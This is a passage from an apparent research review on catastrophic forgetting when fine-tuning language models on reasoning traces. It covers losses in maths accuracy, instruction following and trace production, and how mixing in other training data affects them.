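Each figure has an uncertainty of up to seven points, so many of the smaller differences mean little. Any of the three methods fully restored Qwen's GSM8K score. Changing the loss lowered its score by about ten points on chemistry, the subject the developer wanted to teach, and using traces from a teacher avoided most of that drop. For Olmo, the teacher's traces made every result worse, and no method restored its maths score.

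Lost traces do not fully explain the lost accuracy of DeepSeek's Llama student. Each of the three changes restored complete traces in 99% or 100% of its GSM8K replies, but its accuracy stayed between 68% and 78%, well below the 85.9% it scored before the chemistry tuning. Something in that tuning damaged its arithmetic as well as its tendency to write out its reasoning.

### Which losses other data can prevent

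The variety of tasks in the training data seems to affect a small model's general skills more than the proportion of examples with steps. Flan-T5 and the 7B Qwen model lost most of their general scores after training on traces from a single subject. Training on traces from a thousand tasks did not cause such a loss, even when they made up all of the new data, and neither did training on a large share of traces alongside general instructions. The thesis recommends mixing in other instruction data to protect general ability, but its experiments mix only formats of the same maths problems, so they don't test how much other data is enough.

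Instruction following looks harder to protect. When Xu and colleagues trained their 32B model on a mix of maths and code traces, it kept its average score on general tests (68.8, against 68.1 before) but lost 25 points on IFEval. Using fewer traces won't reliably prevent the loss, since another 32B model lost 23 points after training on just a thousand. Including traces that end in a reply to a request with format instructions would be more promising, but none of these experiments included them.

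Reply length depends less on the mixture's proportions than on whether the model has learned when to reason. The small IBM model writes traces only when given a special instruction, which avoids the extra computation on other requests. Learning to do this required training examples both with and without traces.

Keeping too many ordinary replies in the mix can teach a model to skip its reasoning, a risk that Twist and colleagues measured. Their chemistry data gives one clue about how many a model can tolerate. GPT-5 mini failed to produce a usable trace for 266 of the 2,674 examples, about a tenth, and Twist and colleagues left those in without one. Qwen, Nemotron and DeepSeek's Llama student still wrote complete traces in about 98% or more of their chemistry replies.
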